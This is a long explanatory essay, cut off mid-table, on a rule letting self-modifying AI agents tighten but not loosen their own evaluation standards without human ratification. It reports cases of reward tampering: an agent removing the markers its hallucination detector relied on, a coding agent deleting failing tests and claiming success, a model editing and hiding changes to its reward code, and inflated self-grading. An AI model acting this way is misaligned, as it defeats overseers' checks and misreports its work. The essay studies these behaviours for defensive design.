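# Why only loosening an agent's evaluation standard would require human ratification

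## The rule and the terms it uses

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change some of the parts it runs on. Many current examples consist of a large language model and a harness, the surrounding code that runs the model, supplies its tools and memory, and records and scores its results. These agents edit the harness but not the model. An agent's evaluation standard is the set of criteria, tests and thresholds that determine whether its output, or a change to the agent, passes. Under one proposed safeguard, the agent may make this standard stricter on its own, but a human has to approve any change that makes it more lenient.

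Self-modification usually runs as a loop. As Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) describe it in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, the system proposes changes to its harness, runs the changed variants on tasks, evaluates the results, and keeps the variant it selects. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) gives several examples, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents and creates new ones from it, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools as it works on a software problem.

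Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in a software project. The project accepts a patch (a proposed change to the code) if it passes all 40 tests and a reviewer scores it at least 7 out of 10. The tests, the reviewer's scoring instructions and the minimum score of 7 make up the standard. The evaluator is whatever applies the standard, in this case the program that runs the tests plus the reviewer, who could be a person or another model.

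In practice, an evaluation standard can have several parts. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), the evaluator uses instructions, rubrics (written checks against the task's public requirements) and skills (stored procedures for verifying a result). The system revises these as it runs, but its acceptance rules stay fixed.

One reason to let an agent work on its own evaluation standard is that someone has to write it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Grader?* that self-improvement loops assume a reliable evaluation metric already exists, and they instead develop the metrics alongside the agent's skills. Standards also become outdated. The project in the example will gain features that none of the 40 tests cover, and the agent working on those features may be well placed to write the missing tests.

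An agent that can change its standard can raise its score by loosening the standard instead of improving its work. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. For a coding agent that optimises its acceptance rate and can edit the configuration file, lowering the reviewer minimum from 7 to 6 meets both conditions. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness written in the proof language Lean, says that an agent that can weaken a theorem's statement can likewise get a passing result without improving anything.

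There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues use the term harness tampering for edits that raise measured performance without a matching gain in ability, or that break some other integrity condition. In their example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless edit overwrite the recorded accuracy with 1.0. They had a language model audit the published runs of five self-improving systems, and it flagged at least one case in 18% of iterations for the least affected system and 85% for the most affected. The auditor had classified about nine in ten cases correctly on a test set with planted tampering, so these rates are estimates. They include edits to how a system runs variants or stores results, not just edits to the standard.

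Reward gaming means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a standard without changing it, while reward tampering means changing the process that produces the score. Suppose the coding agent notices that test 12 checks only one input. The agent is gaming if it writes a patch that gives the right answer for that input and no other, and tampering if it deletes the test. Everitt and colleagues also explicitly exclude gaming from their definition of tampering. Tampering can look like routine work. In a worked example in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a coding agent deletes two failing tests, labels the edit "remove flaky tests", and reports that all tests now pass. An agent can also tamper without changing the standard's text. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports an agent that removed the logging its checker relied on, and so got a perfect score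 on a problem it had not solved.

### Revising behaviour and revising the criterion

Most of what a self-modifying agent changes is not its standard. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts self-modification into four depths, according to the deepest thing that changes. Applied to the coding agent, they look like this:

- **Fixed.** The agent writes a patch, and nothing about its own organisation changes.
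- **Local.** The agent changes a low-level rule, such as a stored tip on how to handle date formats.
- **Structural.** The agent changes a control rule or a mechanism of change, such as the procedure by which it decides which tips to revise.
- **Evaluative.** The agent changes the criterion that judges its revisions, for instance by moving the reviewer minimum from 7 to 6.

When the agent rewrites a tip or a procedure, it can judge the result by a fixed criterion and drop a new tip if it leads to fewer accepted patches. It has no such check when it changes the criterion itself, since acceptance under a minimum of 6 is no evidence that 6 was a good choice. Koch describes this difficulty as a lock. Either the old criterion authorises its own replacement, in which case the revision is still valid only by the old criterion, or some other criterion does, and that criterion must be specified. Under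 the ratification rule, the other criterion for a more lenient standard is a human's judgement, while for a stricter standard, a comparison of the two standards is supposed to be enough.

Koch finds "No uncontroversial current example" of an AI system that revises its own criteria, and notes that even the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps selection criteria that its designers specified from outside. Whether a system counts as an example depends on where one draws its boundary. A model does not modify itself when its developers alter its reward function. *Verify by Doing* is a borderline case, because it rewrites its evaluator's rubrics under acceptance rules that it cannot change. The ratification rule therefore mostly concerns a power that designers have seldom given to AI systems on purpose.

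### Tightening, loosening and ratification

Write S for a standard and A(S) for its pass set, meaning all the outputs that S would accept. In the example, A(S) contains every possible patch that passes the 40 tests and scores at least 7, including patches that nobody has written yet. A change from S to a new standard S′ is then

- a *tightening* if A(S′) ⊆ A(S), so that nothing passes that would have failed before;
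- a *loosening* if A(S′) ⊈ A(S), so that at least one output passes that would have failed before.

Every change falls under exactly one of these. Renaming a test leaves the pass set as it was, and therefore counts as a tightening, if a trivial one. A mixed change admits some outputs and excludes others, which makes it a loosening. Assuming the reviewer gives whole-number scores and nothing else changes, some edits to the example standard sort as follows:

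| Edit | Newly passes | Newly fails | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a 41st test | Nothing | Patches that fail only the new test | Tightening |
| Raise the minimum from 7 to 8 | Nothing | Patches that score 7 | Tightening |
| Lower the minimum from 7 to 6 | Patches that score 6 | Nothing | Loosening |
| Delete test 12 | Patches that fail only test 12 | Nothing | Loosening |
| Delete test 12 and raise the minimum to 9 | Patches that fail only test 12 and score 9 or 10 | Patches that score 7 or 8 | Mixed, so a loosening |

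An edit counts as loosening if it admits even one patch that the old standard would have rejected, however many others it shuts out. The edit in the last row therefore counts as loosening, even though the project would probably accept far fewer patches than before and most people would call the new standard tougher.

Ratification means that an authorised human approves a specific change before it takes effect. In the example, a project maintainer reads the edit that lowers the minimum to 6 and merges it. General permission given last month to "adjust the tests as needed" would not count because it did not concern this edit, and approval the day after the edit took effect would be too late.

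With these terms the rule is short. Let S be the standard in force and S′ the standard that the agent proposes:

> If A(S′) ⊆ A(S), the agent may put S′ into effect without human approval. Otherwise S′ takes effect only after ratification, and S remains in force until then.

Let R be the last standard a human ratified, and suppose the agent has since replaced it on its own with S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ in turn. Each change was a tightening, so A(R) ⊇ A(S₁) ⊇ A(S₂) ⊇ … ⊇ A(Sₙ). Anything that passes today would therefore also have passed under R, no matter how many edits came in between, though many patches that R would have accepted may now fail.

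The rule compares a proposal with the standard in force, which makes it awkward for the agent to correct its own mistakes. If the agent adds a 41st test on Monday and finds on Tuesday that the test is faulty, removing it is a loosening and needs human ratification, even though the removal only restores what the human had already approved. Comparing proposals with R instead would let the agent remove the faulty test itself, and the guarantee would still hold. It would also let the agent tighten and relax the standard at will anywhere inside A(R), which the stated rule forbids.

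### Where the rule comes from

The closest published form of the rule is in Soni's *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026). The paper describes Antahkarana, an open runtime for agents that continue to learn after deployment, and lists six invariants that every new release must preserve. One of them, "monotone tightening", lets the system make its own policy stricter on its own but requires a human to merge any change that loosens it. "Policy" here means rules about what the agent may do. A control component scores each intended action for novelty and risk, then returns one of four verdicts, from allowing the action to blocking it. The policy rules set the thresholds and the blocked categories.

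A change to the policy goes through these steps:

1. The improver, which is the part of the system that proposes changes, writes an edit in a restricted format. The format has terms for policy rules and no terms for the machinery that judges edits, so the improver cannot even express a change to that machinery.
2. A fixed pipeline, which the system cannot modify, tests the proposed policy. The tests include a collection of prompt injections (hostile text meant to hijack the agent) and a check that the new policy outperforms the default on recorded cases.
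3. The pipeline compares the predicted effect of the edit on recorded cases with the measured effect, and closes the proposal if the prediction was wrong.
4. The pipeline works out from an ordering of policies whether the edit tightens or loosens. The improver's own description of its edit carries no weight.
5. A tightening that has passed every stage can take effect automatically. A loosening waits for a human to merge it.

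Soni's procedure is more demanding than the bare rule, which would let any tightening through untested. Under the procedure, even a stricter policy has to pass a test, and if a proposer wrongly predicts the effect of its own edit, the procedure rejects the edit whether it tightens or loosens the standard.

The evidence that the procedure works is thin. Soni demonstrates one policy change that the system proposed for itself, a lower threshold for notifications. That change was a tightening, so no human was asked to review a loosening. All the results come from Soni's own test suite, and Soni calls them self-graded and names this as the fundamental limitation.

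Marín and Chaudhary (2026) treated the two directions differently three months before Soni did, in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. They required every intervention by a system that governs agents to restrict what the agent may do or leave it unchanged, and stated this requirement as set inclusion. Their automatic controller can tighten its thresholds or stop the agent, but it can never relax the thresholds. They accept that a human operator must therefore act to recover from excessive tightening.

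*Progent* (2025) applies the asymmetry to the tools an agent may call, with nearly the same mathematics. A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows, and a solver checks whether a new policy P′ satisfies A(P′) ⊆ A(P). A narrower policy takes effect automatically, and a wider one requires explicit approval. That approval is weaker than ratification because users can configure the system to grant it automatically. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) has a less closely related rule, under which an agent's lower-level goals may narrow the higher ones but not override them, and changing the founding mission or the privacy policy requires the owner's approval.

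All of these rules govern what an agent may do or aim at, whereas an evaluation standard determines which of its results count as good. The literature on evaluation standards mostly recommends outside control without distinguishing stricter criteria from more lenient ones. *L3M* recommends that someone other than the optimiser hold the specification and the evaluation criteria. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that teams can require sign-off on any threshold change from someone outside the group that releases the agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision, and for a way to tell authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift.

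The asymmetry in the rule for evaluation standards comes from work on permissions, and the outside approver comes from work on evaluation. Crediting the rule to Soni would be a stretch, because Soni states monotone tightening for policy rules. When a later release lets the system improve its own capability, Soni doesn't let the improver change the acceptance criteria at all.

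## The argument for treating the two directions differently

The case for asking a human about loosenings but not about tightenings rests on four premises:

1. An agent rewarded for passing gains from a lower bar and not from a higher one.
2. A mistaken tightening costs less than a mistaken loosening and is easier to undo.
3. Human attention is scarce, so it should go where mistakes are worst.
4. Tightenings that no human has approved cannot add up to a loosening.

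Because an agent has an incentive to loosen its standard, mistaken loosenings are more likely than mistaken tightenings, and they also do more harm. If both claims hold, a reviewer's time is better spent on loosenings. Without the fourth premise, an agent might take many unreviewed steps to a lenient standard that it could not adopt in one. Only this premise has a proof. The others are generalisations about agents and tasks, and they have exceptions.

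### Who gains from a lower bar

Suppose an agent earns 1 when its output passes and 0 when it fails. If A(S′) ⊆ A(S), every output that passes under S′ also passes under S. However the agent works, it is no more likely to pass under S′ than under S, so tightening the standard from S to S′ cannot raise its expected reward. A change that only adds to the pass set cannot lower the expected reward and often raises it immediately. If one in five of the coding agent's patches passes all 40 tests but scores exactly 6, lowering the reviewer minimum from 7 to 6 raises its acceptance rate by 20 percentage points without any improvement in its work.

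Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a related result for an agent that acts repeatedly and earns between 0 and 1 each time. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) Suppose manipulation is always available and always earns 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, manipulating forever earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly once and then doing whatever earns the most yields at most r + γ/(1 − γ) on average. Manipulating forever therefore earns at least 1 − r more, however patient the agent is.

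They then tested whether language models learn to do this. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

- **Control.** An external measure of accuracy set the reward.
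- **Honest.** The model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's grade was the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference in grading between them comes from the link to reward.

The gap was widest on summarisation. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external grading, both were around 0.20. Grade inflation, meaning the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest one. Some of that 0.55 may arise because accuracy was a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary rarely scores close to 1. The difference between the two conditions, 0.37, is therefore the better estimate of how much inflation the incentive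 added. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic even while keeping an accuracy of 0.75.

Neither model edited a standard, but a grader that gives nearly everything top marks accepts nearly everything, as it would if the standard had been greatly loosened. The experiment's main limits are the size of the models and the simplicity of the manipulation, which was just writing down a high number. A larger model might not inflate its grades, or might do so more subtly.

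A self-improvement loop can produce the same kind of result by selection, without training the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the agent that removed its checker's logging. The researchers wanted to stop agents from hallucinating tool use. Given a very long input, the underlying model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result, such as a report of passing tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the harness insert markers whenever a tool really ran, then searched the model's text for copies of those markers. An agent could score up to 2, averaged over three software tasks, for avoiding hallucination and using tools in every call to the model.

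Over 150 iterations, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented tool output from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In the second, the agent replaced the markers that the detector relied on with a different log format, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. A comment in the code described the edit as a move to a structured format. The hallucinations remained, but the detector could no longer find them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and report that this sort of hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. The case shows how the incentive works, though the agent disabled the detector rather than changing the scoring criteria.

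In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattery to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to its own reward code. It edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never attempted this in 100,000 trials. The researchers had built the settings to reward dishonesty and had told the model that it was in training, and models have become far more capable since. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will lower its standard whenever it has the incentive and the ability.

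Standards can also become lenient without any incentive. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and then mark their own answers without seeing the correct ones. No reward depended on the marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, while GPT-5.4 did so for 41% and GPT-5.4-mini for 54%, though differences in how the researchers checked the answers make the models hard to compare. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, graders may become more permissive when standards change, with no gain in capability. So a human has reason to review a loosened standard even when the agent has no interest in cheating.

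#### Agents that gain from a higher bar, or from no change

The other half of the premise, that agents never gain from a stricter standard, is weaker. The short proof above assumes that the agent's reward depends only on whether its own output passes. An agent that competes with others under the same standard could profit from adding a test that its patches pass and its rivals' patches fail. An agent rewarded for finding faults could also gain from a stricter standard.

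There can also be honest reasons to make a test harder. Once every candidate passes, the test can't be used to tell which one is best. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that makes its evaluation harder as the agent improves for this reason. The ratification rule allows this, since an agent may tighten its standard without approval. The competitive cases are more awkward for the rule because the agent gains from a change that no human has to see.

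Everitt and colleagues describe agents for which even the first half of the premise fails. If xₜ is the state of the world at time t and rₜ is the reward function in force then, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of rₜ(xₜ), so it can gain by changing later reward functions. A *current-reward-function agent* at time k maximises the sum of rₖ(xₜ) over future times, so it judges the whole future by the function it has now. A coding agent built this way would judge next month's patches by today's minimum of 7, so it would gain nothing by lowering the minimum to 6 tomorrow.

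Such an agent may still care about changes to its reward function, depending on how it plans:

- One version takes into account that its later self will act on whatever function is then in force. A change would set that later self to work on different goals, so the agent has an incentive to prevent it.
- The other version plans as if it would choose all its future actions by the present function. It has no incentive either to cause changes or to prevent them.

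Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects the function, and two other squares are switches that let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary agent does best by making both rocks and diamonds rewarding and then collecting both. The agent that anticipates its later self avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores later changes doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds as intended.

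So an agent with no reason to lower its own standards may still resist a correction that humans want. The ratification rule doesn't prevent this, because it restricts the changes an agent makes, not the changes it obstructs. The agent that ignores later changes looks ideal in a result that assumes the reward function is private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world. But evaluation standards are often public. Other developers read the project's tests and adjust their work to them, so an agent could have reasons to alter the tests to influence those developers.

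Developers may also get one kind of agent or the other without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues point to analyses of two standard learning algorithms, which suggest that some variants of SARSA produce agents that anticipate later changes, while Q-learning may produce agents that ignore them. Without evidence that an agent ignores such changes, it seems prudent to assume that it will have an incentive to influence its score if it can.

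### Which mistakes are easier to undo

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposed framework for governing robots after deployment, gives the clearest form of the recoverability argument. A certificate records what a robot can do and where it may operate, and monitors compare the robot's later behaviour with that baseline. If they confirm a large enough deviation, the robot's authority shrinks automatically. If the robot does better than its baseline over a sustained period, it becomes eligible for wider authority, but a designated human body must confirm that the improvement is genuine.

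Eide and Holt call this the asymmetry principle. Restricting a robot when it seems to have drifted is, in their words, "conservative and recoverable". Giving it more freedom because a metric improved is neither, since the improvement may not carry over to new conditions. Marín and Chaudhary make the same point about software agents. If the system blocks a legitimate operation, a human can review and reverse the decision, but if it allows a fraudulent payment, the money may be gone.

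The same argument applies to the coding example. If the agent adds a faulty test, good patches wait in a queue until someone removes the test. If the agent deletes a sound test, a bad patch may ship and corrupt users' data, and other code may come to depend on it. Restoring the test then stops further bad patches but doesn't repair the data.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured how well changes to an agent can be undone. They edited the prompts of agents handling simulated airline customers, then tried two ways of reversing the edits. Without any edit, 95% of the test tasks came out the same from one run to the next. Restoring a saved copy of the old prompt gave the same level of agreement. When there was no saved copy and the system had to write a new edit to reverse the old one, agreement fell 16 points below the corresponding level for unedited prompts.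 The approval gate rejected all three of these attempted reversals, so an agent that depended on them would have kept the original edit.

They also found that edits, while in force, changed the outcomes of 17% of tasks, beyond normal variation. Reversing the edits later could not repair those outcomes. This matters for premise 2 because a standard is normally text, and a saved copy restores it as easily after a tightening as after a loosening. The asymmetry must therefore come from what happened before the standard was restored. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the edits changed prompts, not standards, and the 17% includes outcomes that improved.

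The ratification rule also makes mistaken tightenings harder to undo. The agent can reverse a pure loosening immediately on its own, but it needs a human's approval to remove a faulty test, and the test keeps doing harm while the request waits for review.

Some restrictions are themselves dangerous. Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that loses its authority while lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Under their protocol, the robot brings the patient to a safe position before handing over to a human operator. Similarly, a stricter evaluation standard could apply only to new work, while work already in review is finished under the old standard.

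Eide and Holt also argue that a framework needs a clear way to restore authority, because operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems. ARC-2 therefore lets a suspended robot return in stages, starting with a period in which humans confirm each consequential action. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework on real or simulated operations.

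Even work that supports the premise shows how much it depends on the setting. Part of Marín and Chaudhary's system learns which alarm thresholds to use, and it loses 2 points for wrongly blocking an action but only 1 for missing an anomaly. They present these penalties as reflecting their conservative approach, yet the penalties treat a wrongful block as the worse error. There may be good operational reasons for that, but it means that nobody can tell which error is worse from the words "stricter" and "looser" alone.

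### Where to spend the reviewer's time

People do not have time to review every change in both directions. Wang and Qi note that repairing agents by hand does not scale with the number of agents a platform hosts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common ways to limit human review. A person can approve consequential actions in advance, inspect results before they become final, or step in only when there is a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. The ratification rule takes the third approach, with loosening as the warning sign.

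A simple cost rule shows when this makes sense. Let p be the chance that a change is a mistake, L the loss that a review would avoid if it is one, and c the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile when

> p × L > c.

The figures below are illustrative. The first two rows describe the coding project, and the other two a hospital system.

| Change | Chance of error | Avoidable loss | Expected loss | Cost of review | Review it? |
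|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening, coding project | 10% | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | Yes |
| Tightening, coding project | 10% | $200 | $20 | $50 | No |
| Loosening, hospital alerts | 10% | $200 | $20 | $50 | No |
| Tightening, hospital alerts | 10% | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | Yes |

For the coding project, a loosening is worth reviewing whenever the chance of error is above 1%, and a tightening only when that chance is above 25%. Suppose the agent proposes 20 loosenings and 80 tightenings in a month. Reviewing all 100 costs $5,000 and avoids $11,600 in expected losses, for a net gain of $6,600. Reviewing only the loosenings costs $1,000 and avoids $10,000, for a net gain of $9,000.

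L includes only the loss a review would prevent. If the reviewer catches half of the bad loosenings, the expected benefit of each review falls from $500 to $250, and if the reviewer catches fewer than one in ten, the review costs more than it saves. Tired reviewers catch less, which is another reason not to send them 80 low-stakes changes a month.

Review can be justified for loosening but not for tightening even when mistakes in both directions cost the same. Suppose any mistake costs $400, but an agent that profits from a lower bar gets 20% of its loosenings wrong and only 5% of its tightenings. The expected loss is then $80 per loosening and $20 per tightening, so only loosenings justify a $50 review. The rule could therefore be justified without premise 2 if the incentive in premise 1 were strong enough, or without premise 1 if the difference in costs in premise 2 were large enough.

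In the hospital case, the order of the costs reverses. The agent screens alerts about patients, and an alert reaches a nurse only if it passes the standard. A mistaken loosening lets through false alarms that waste $200 of staff time, while a mistaken tightening holds back a real emergency, and $5,000 is if anything too low an estimate of that cost. Under the cost rule, a human should review the tightenings and leave the loosenings to the agent, which is the opposite of what the ratification rule requires.

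The rule fits best when the harm comes from outputs that pass the standard. Where withholding an alert could cause the harm, the designers could treat the decision to withhold as the output that has to pass. Tightening the standard for alerts would then loosen the standard for withholding them, so the change would need human ratification.

Direction is only a proxy for expected loss, but applying the cost rule to each change separately would require someone to estimate p and L. The agent usually knows most about its own proposal, and an agent that gains from a lower bar also gains from a low estimate of the risk. Direction does not depend on the agent's forecast. Designers can still use the cost rule beforehand to check that mistaken loosenings cause greater losses than mistaken tightenings in their setting.

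Wang and Qi ration human attention differently, without regard to the direction of a change. Their rule lets a change go live without human approval if the system has kept the old version and has measured how well its verifier (the program or model that approves changes) agrees with a trusted one. Keeping the old version of a written standard is easy, so for evaluation standards the rule would rely almost entirely on the verifier.

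The researchers' own platform shows how that can go wrong. One of its gates used a language model to score the diversity of training data, with instructions to penalise data dominated by a few sources. When the researchers varied how unbalanced the data were, the model in the deployed configuration returned the same score, 0.250, in all 40 runs and reported no error.

Adding more model reviewers may not help if they share the same blind spots. When Asadolahi and colleagues had three GPT-5.4 models re-mark Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, the models' unanimous verdicts were right only 21% of the time. A verifier that looked up outside evidence had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.29 for the best single judge. Such verifiers might eventually take over some of the work that the ratification rule gives to humans. For now, the results suggest reserving human attention for the cases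 where mistakes would do the most harm, rather than replacing it with a second model's opinion.

### Why tightenings cannot add up to a loosening

As before, R is the last ratified standard and S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are the agent's own later replacements. With S₀ = R, a short induction proves that A(Sₙ) ⊆ A(R) for every n.

*Base case.* When n = 0, the two sets are identical.

*Inductive step.* Suppose A(Sₖ) ⊆ A(R), and take any output x in A(Sₖ₊₁). The agent moved from Sₖ to Sₖ₊₁ without ratification, so the change was a tightening and A(Sₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(Sₖ). Hence x is in A(Sₖ), and by the assumption it is also in A(R). Since x could be any output in A(Sₖ₊₁), it follows that A(Sₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(R). ∎

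An output that R would reject can therefore pass only after a human approves a further change to the standard. The newly approved standard then becomes R, and the same argument applies to it.

The proof depends on every comparison being correct and on the evaluator applying each standard as written. Even if just 1% of the changes classified as tightenings were really loosenings, a run of 100 such changes would have about a 37% chance of containing no loosenings, assuming the errors were independent.

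Most checks on self-modification don't accumulate so neatly. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed new rules for its own behaviour, and an external program replayed past cases to decide which rules to keep. Of the 383 rejections decided by replay, 211 were of rules that fixed the original failure but damaged behaviour the system was supposed to protect. Performance still declined as the number of approved rules grew. Each round of checking covered at most two protected cases, so a rule could do damage elsewhere undetected.

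In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that, in theory, a chain of accepted updates can similarly raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls. Comparing pass sets avoids this drift because the comparison covers every possible output and allows no tolerance. A rule that allowed "slightly" more lenient standards without ratification would lose that guarantee. If reviewers gave fractional scores, 20 reductions of 0.1 would lower the minimum from 7 to 5.

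The guarantee is strong partly because it is narrow. Moser and colleagues also prove that, in the fully general setting, no procedure that always finishes can both reject every update that is not an improvement and find every available improvement. The ratification rule only limits which outputs can pass, and is not meant to judge whether an update improves the agent or to find improvements.

Accepted work may therefore still be bad. If none of the original 40 tests checks whether a patch exposes users' passwords, a patch that does so can pass under R and keep passing after any number of unrelated tightenings. If the new tests mostly exclude good patches, the share of accepted patches that are bad can even rise. An agent could also use tightenings to choose which acceptable outputs survive. These limits do not make the guarantee worthless, because a human approved R, faults included, and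 the fourth premise is only that unreviewed edits cannot add outputs that R excludes.

Tightening could also produce a standard that accepts nothing. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a standard that rejects every patch counts as a tightening of any other. An agent could reach such a standard in one step by adding a test that no patch can pass, or approach it gradually without meaning to. If each tightening excludes 5% of the good patches that still pass, only about 8% of those that passed originally will remain after 50 changes.

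Eide and Holt identify the same danger in their field. If a robot's authority depended on the worst reading ever recorded, occasional sensor faults would drive it towards zero. They therefore hold back unusual readings until they are confirmed, and reset the baseline when the robot is recertified. Marín and Chaudhary limit how far their automatic controller can tighten each threshold. If safety would require going further, the controller stops the agent. Whether stopping is safe depends on the job. A coding project can usually go a week without new patches, but a hospital ward whose standard lets no alerts through has lost its monitoring.

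## How to tell whether a change loosens the standard

The ratification rule works only if a person or program can tell whether a change tightens or loosens the standard. This is often easy, as when a change adds a test or raises the minimum score. If an output has to pass every check on a list, a maintainer can tell that adding a check tightens the standard without understanding the check itself.

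Even here, the evaluator has to count a crash in the new test as a failure and run each test in isolation. If the 41st test could overwrite a file that test 12 reads, a patch that used to fail test 12 might start to pass it.

Edits to an existing check are harder to classify. Suppose test 12 expects dates in the wrong format, and the agent corrects the test. Patches that use the right format now pass, and patches that use the wrong one now fail. The correction both loosens and tightens the standard, so it needs human approval, although nearly any maintainer would welcome it.

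### A higher pass mark can admit new work

Changes to the weights in a score are usually mixed as well. Suppose the reviewer rates each patch out of 10 for correctness and for clarity, the two ratings count equally, and a patch needs an overall score of 7. The agent proposes to give correctness 70% of the weight and clarity 30%, and to raise the pass mark to 7.5. Most people would call the new standard tougher, but it admits a patch that the old one rejected:

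| Ratings (correctness, clarity) | Old score, pass mark 7 | New score, pass mark 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 4) | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, fails | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, passes |
| (5, 9) | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.0, passes | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2, fails |

With whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, a patch can receive 121 different pairs of ratings. The old standard accepts 28 of them and the new one 22. Nine pairs newly fail, but the edit is a loosening because three newly pass, namely (9, 4), (10, 3) and (10, 2). To turn it into a tightening, the agent would have to raise the pass mark to 8, since the highest new score among the pairs that used to fail is 7.9, for (10, 3). Only 15 pairs would then pass.

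Some systems already adjust weights automatically. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) train language models on medical questions and score the answers against weighted rubrics. After each stage of training, they give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails more often than average, and less weight to the rest. They cap each adjustment at a factor of 1.2, which limits the size of the effect but doesn't determine whether the standard becomes looser or stricter. In a standard with a fixed pass mark, such a change would usually pass some answers that failed before and fail some that passed.

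An edit that widens an agent's permissions can also unexpectedly remove some. *Agenra* (2026), which introduces a language for rules about what agents may do, gives an example. Of the 21 possible sequences of at most two steps, the policy permitted 11 before the edit and 15 after it, but it no longer permitted one of the original 11. In a separate analysis of 67 systematically altered policies, five permitted too much, 22 blocked legitimate work, and two did both.

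### What a pass permits

The direction a number moves is a poor guide to whether a change loosens the standard. After some near misses, the self-proposed policy change in Soni's runtime lowered the notify threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. Actions with a risk score between 0.59 and 0.80 then triggered a notification too. The change tightened the standard because fewer actions could go ahead unannounced.

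Suppose an agent has to report a safety incident once the evidence for it reaches 0.59, and it raises the threshold to 0.80. The agent will now report fewer incidents, even though the higher number looks stricter. If "passing" means that an incident qualifies for a report, the pass set has shrunk, and the agent can make the change alone under the ratification rule. If "passing" means that the agent may stay silent, the pass set has grown, and a human has to approve the change. As with the hospital alerts, the designers need to decide which outcome counts as the permission, and do so for every threshold before the agent proposes any edits.

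Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, have two thresholds of this sort in one system. Their guardrail decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead. A language model proposes new rules for it, some allowing actions and others refusing them, and a rule takes effect only when enough past cases support it. If a rule has been right n times and never wrong, the median estimate of its error rate is

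> 1 − 0.5^(1/(n + 1)).

This falls below their 5% limit at n = 13. A rule with one case against it needs about 32 cases in its favour, and a rule with two against it needs about 51.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same limit for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them, but designers can set the two separately. Demanding more evidence for rules that allow actions delays permissions, which makes the guardrail stricter or leaves it unchanged. Demanding more evidence for rules that refuse actions delays prohibitions. This delay loosens the guardrail if the system allows actions that no rule covers, and changes nothing if the system refuses them by default. In one of their experiments, a language model judged the uncovered actions, so nobody could tell from the rules alone whether the delay would loosen the guardrail.

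### Looser than what?

Whether a change loosens the standard depends on what the new standard is compared with. Koch makes the general point that any definite guarantee about self-modification is relative to a context that stays stable while someone makes the judgement. The ratification rule has two natural points of comparison. The rule stated earlier is *step-relative*, because it compares a proposed standard S′ with the standard in force. A *baseline-relative* rule compares S′ with the last ratified standard, R, and lets the agent make the change without ratification if A(S′) ⊆ A(R).

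Suppose R contains 40 tests and a minimum score of 7, and the agent proposes these edits in order:

| Edit | Step-relative rule | Baseline-relative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add test 41 | Takes effect | Takes effect |
| Raise the minimum from 7 to 8 | Takes effect | Takes effect |
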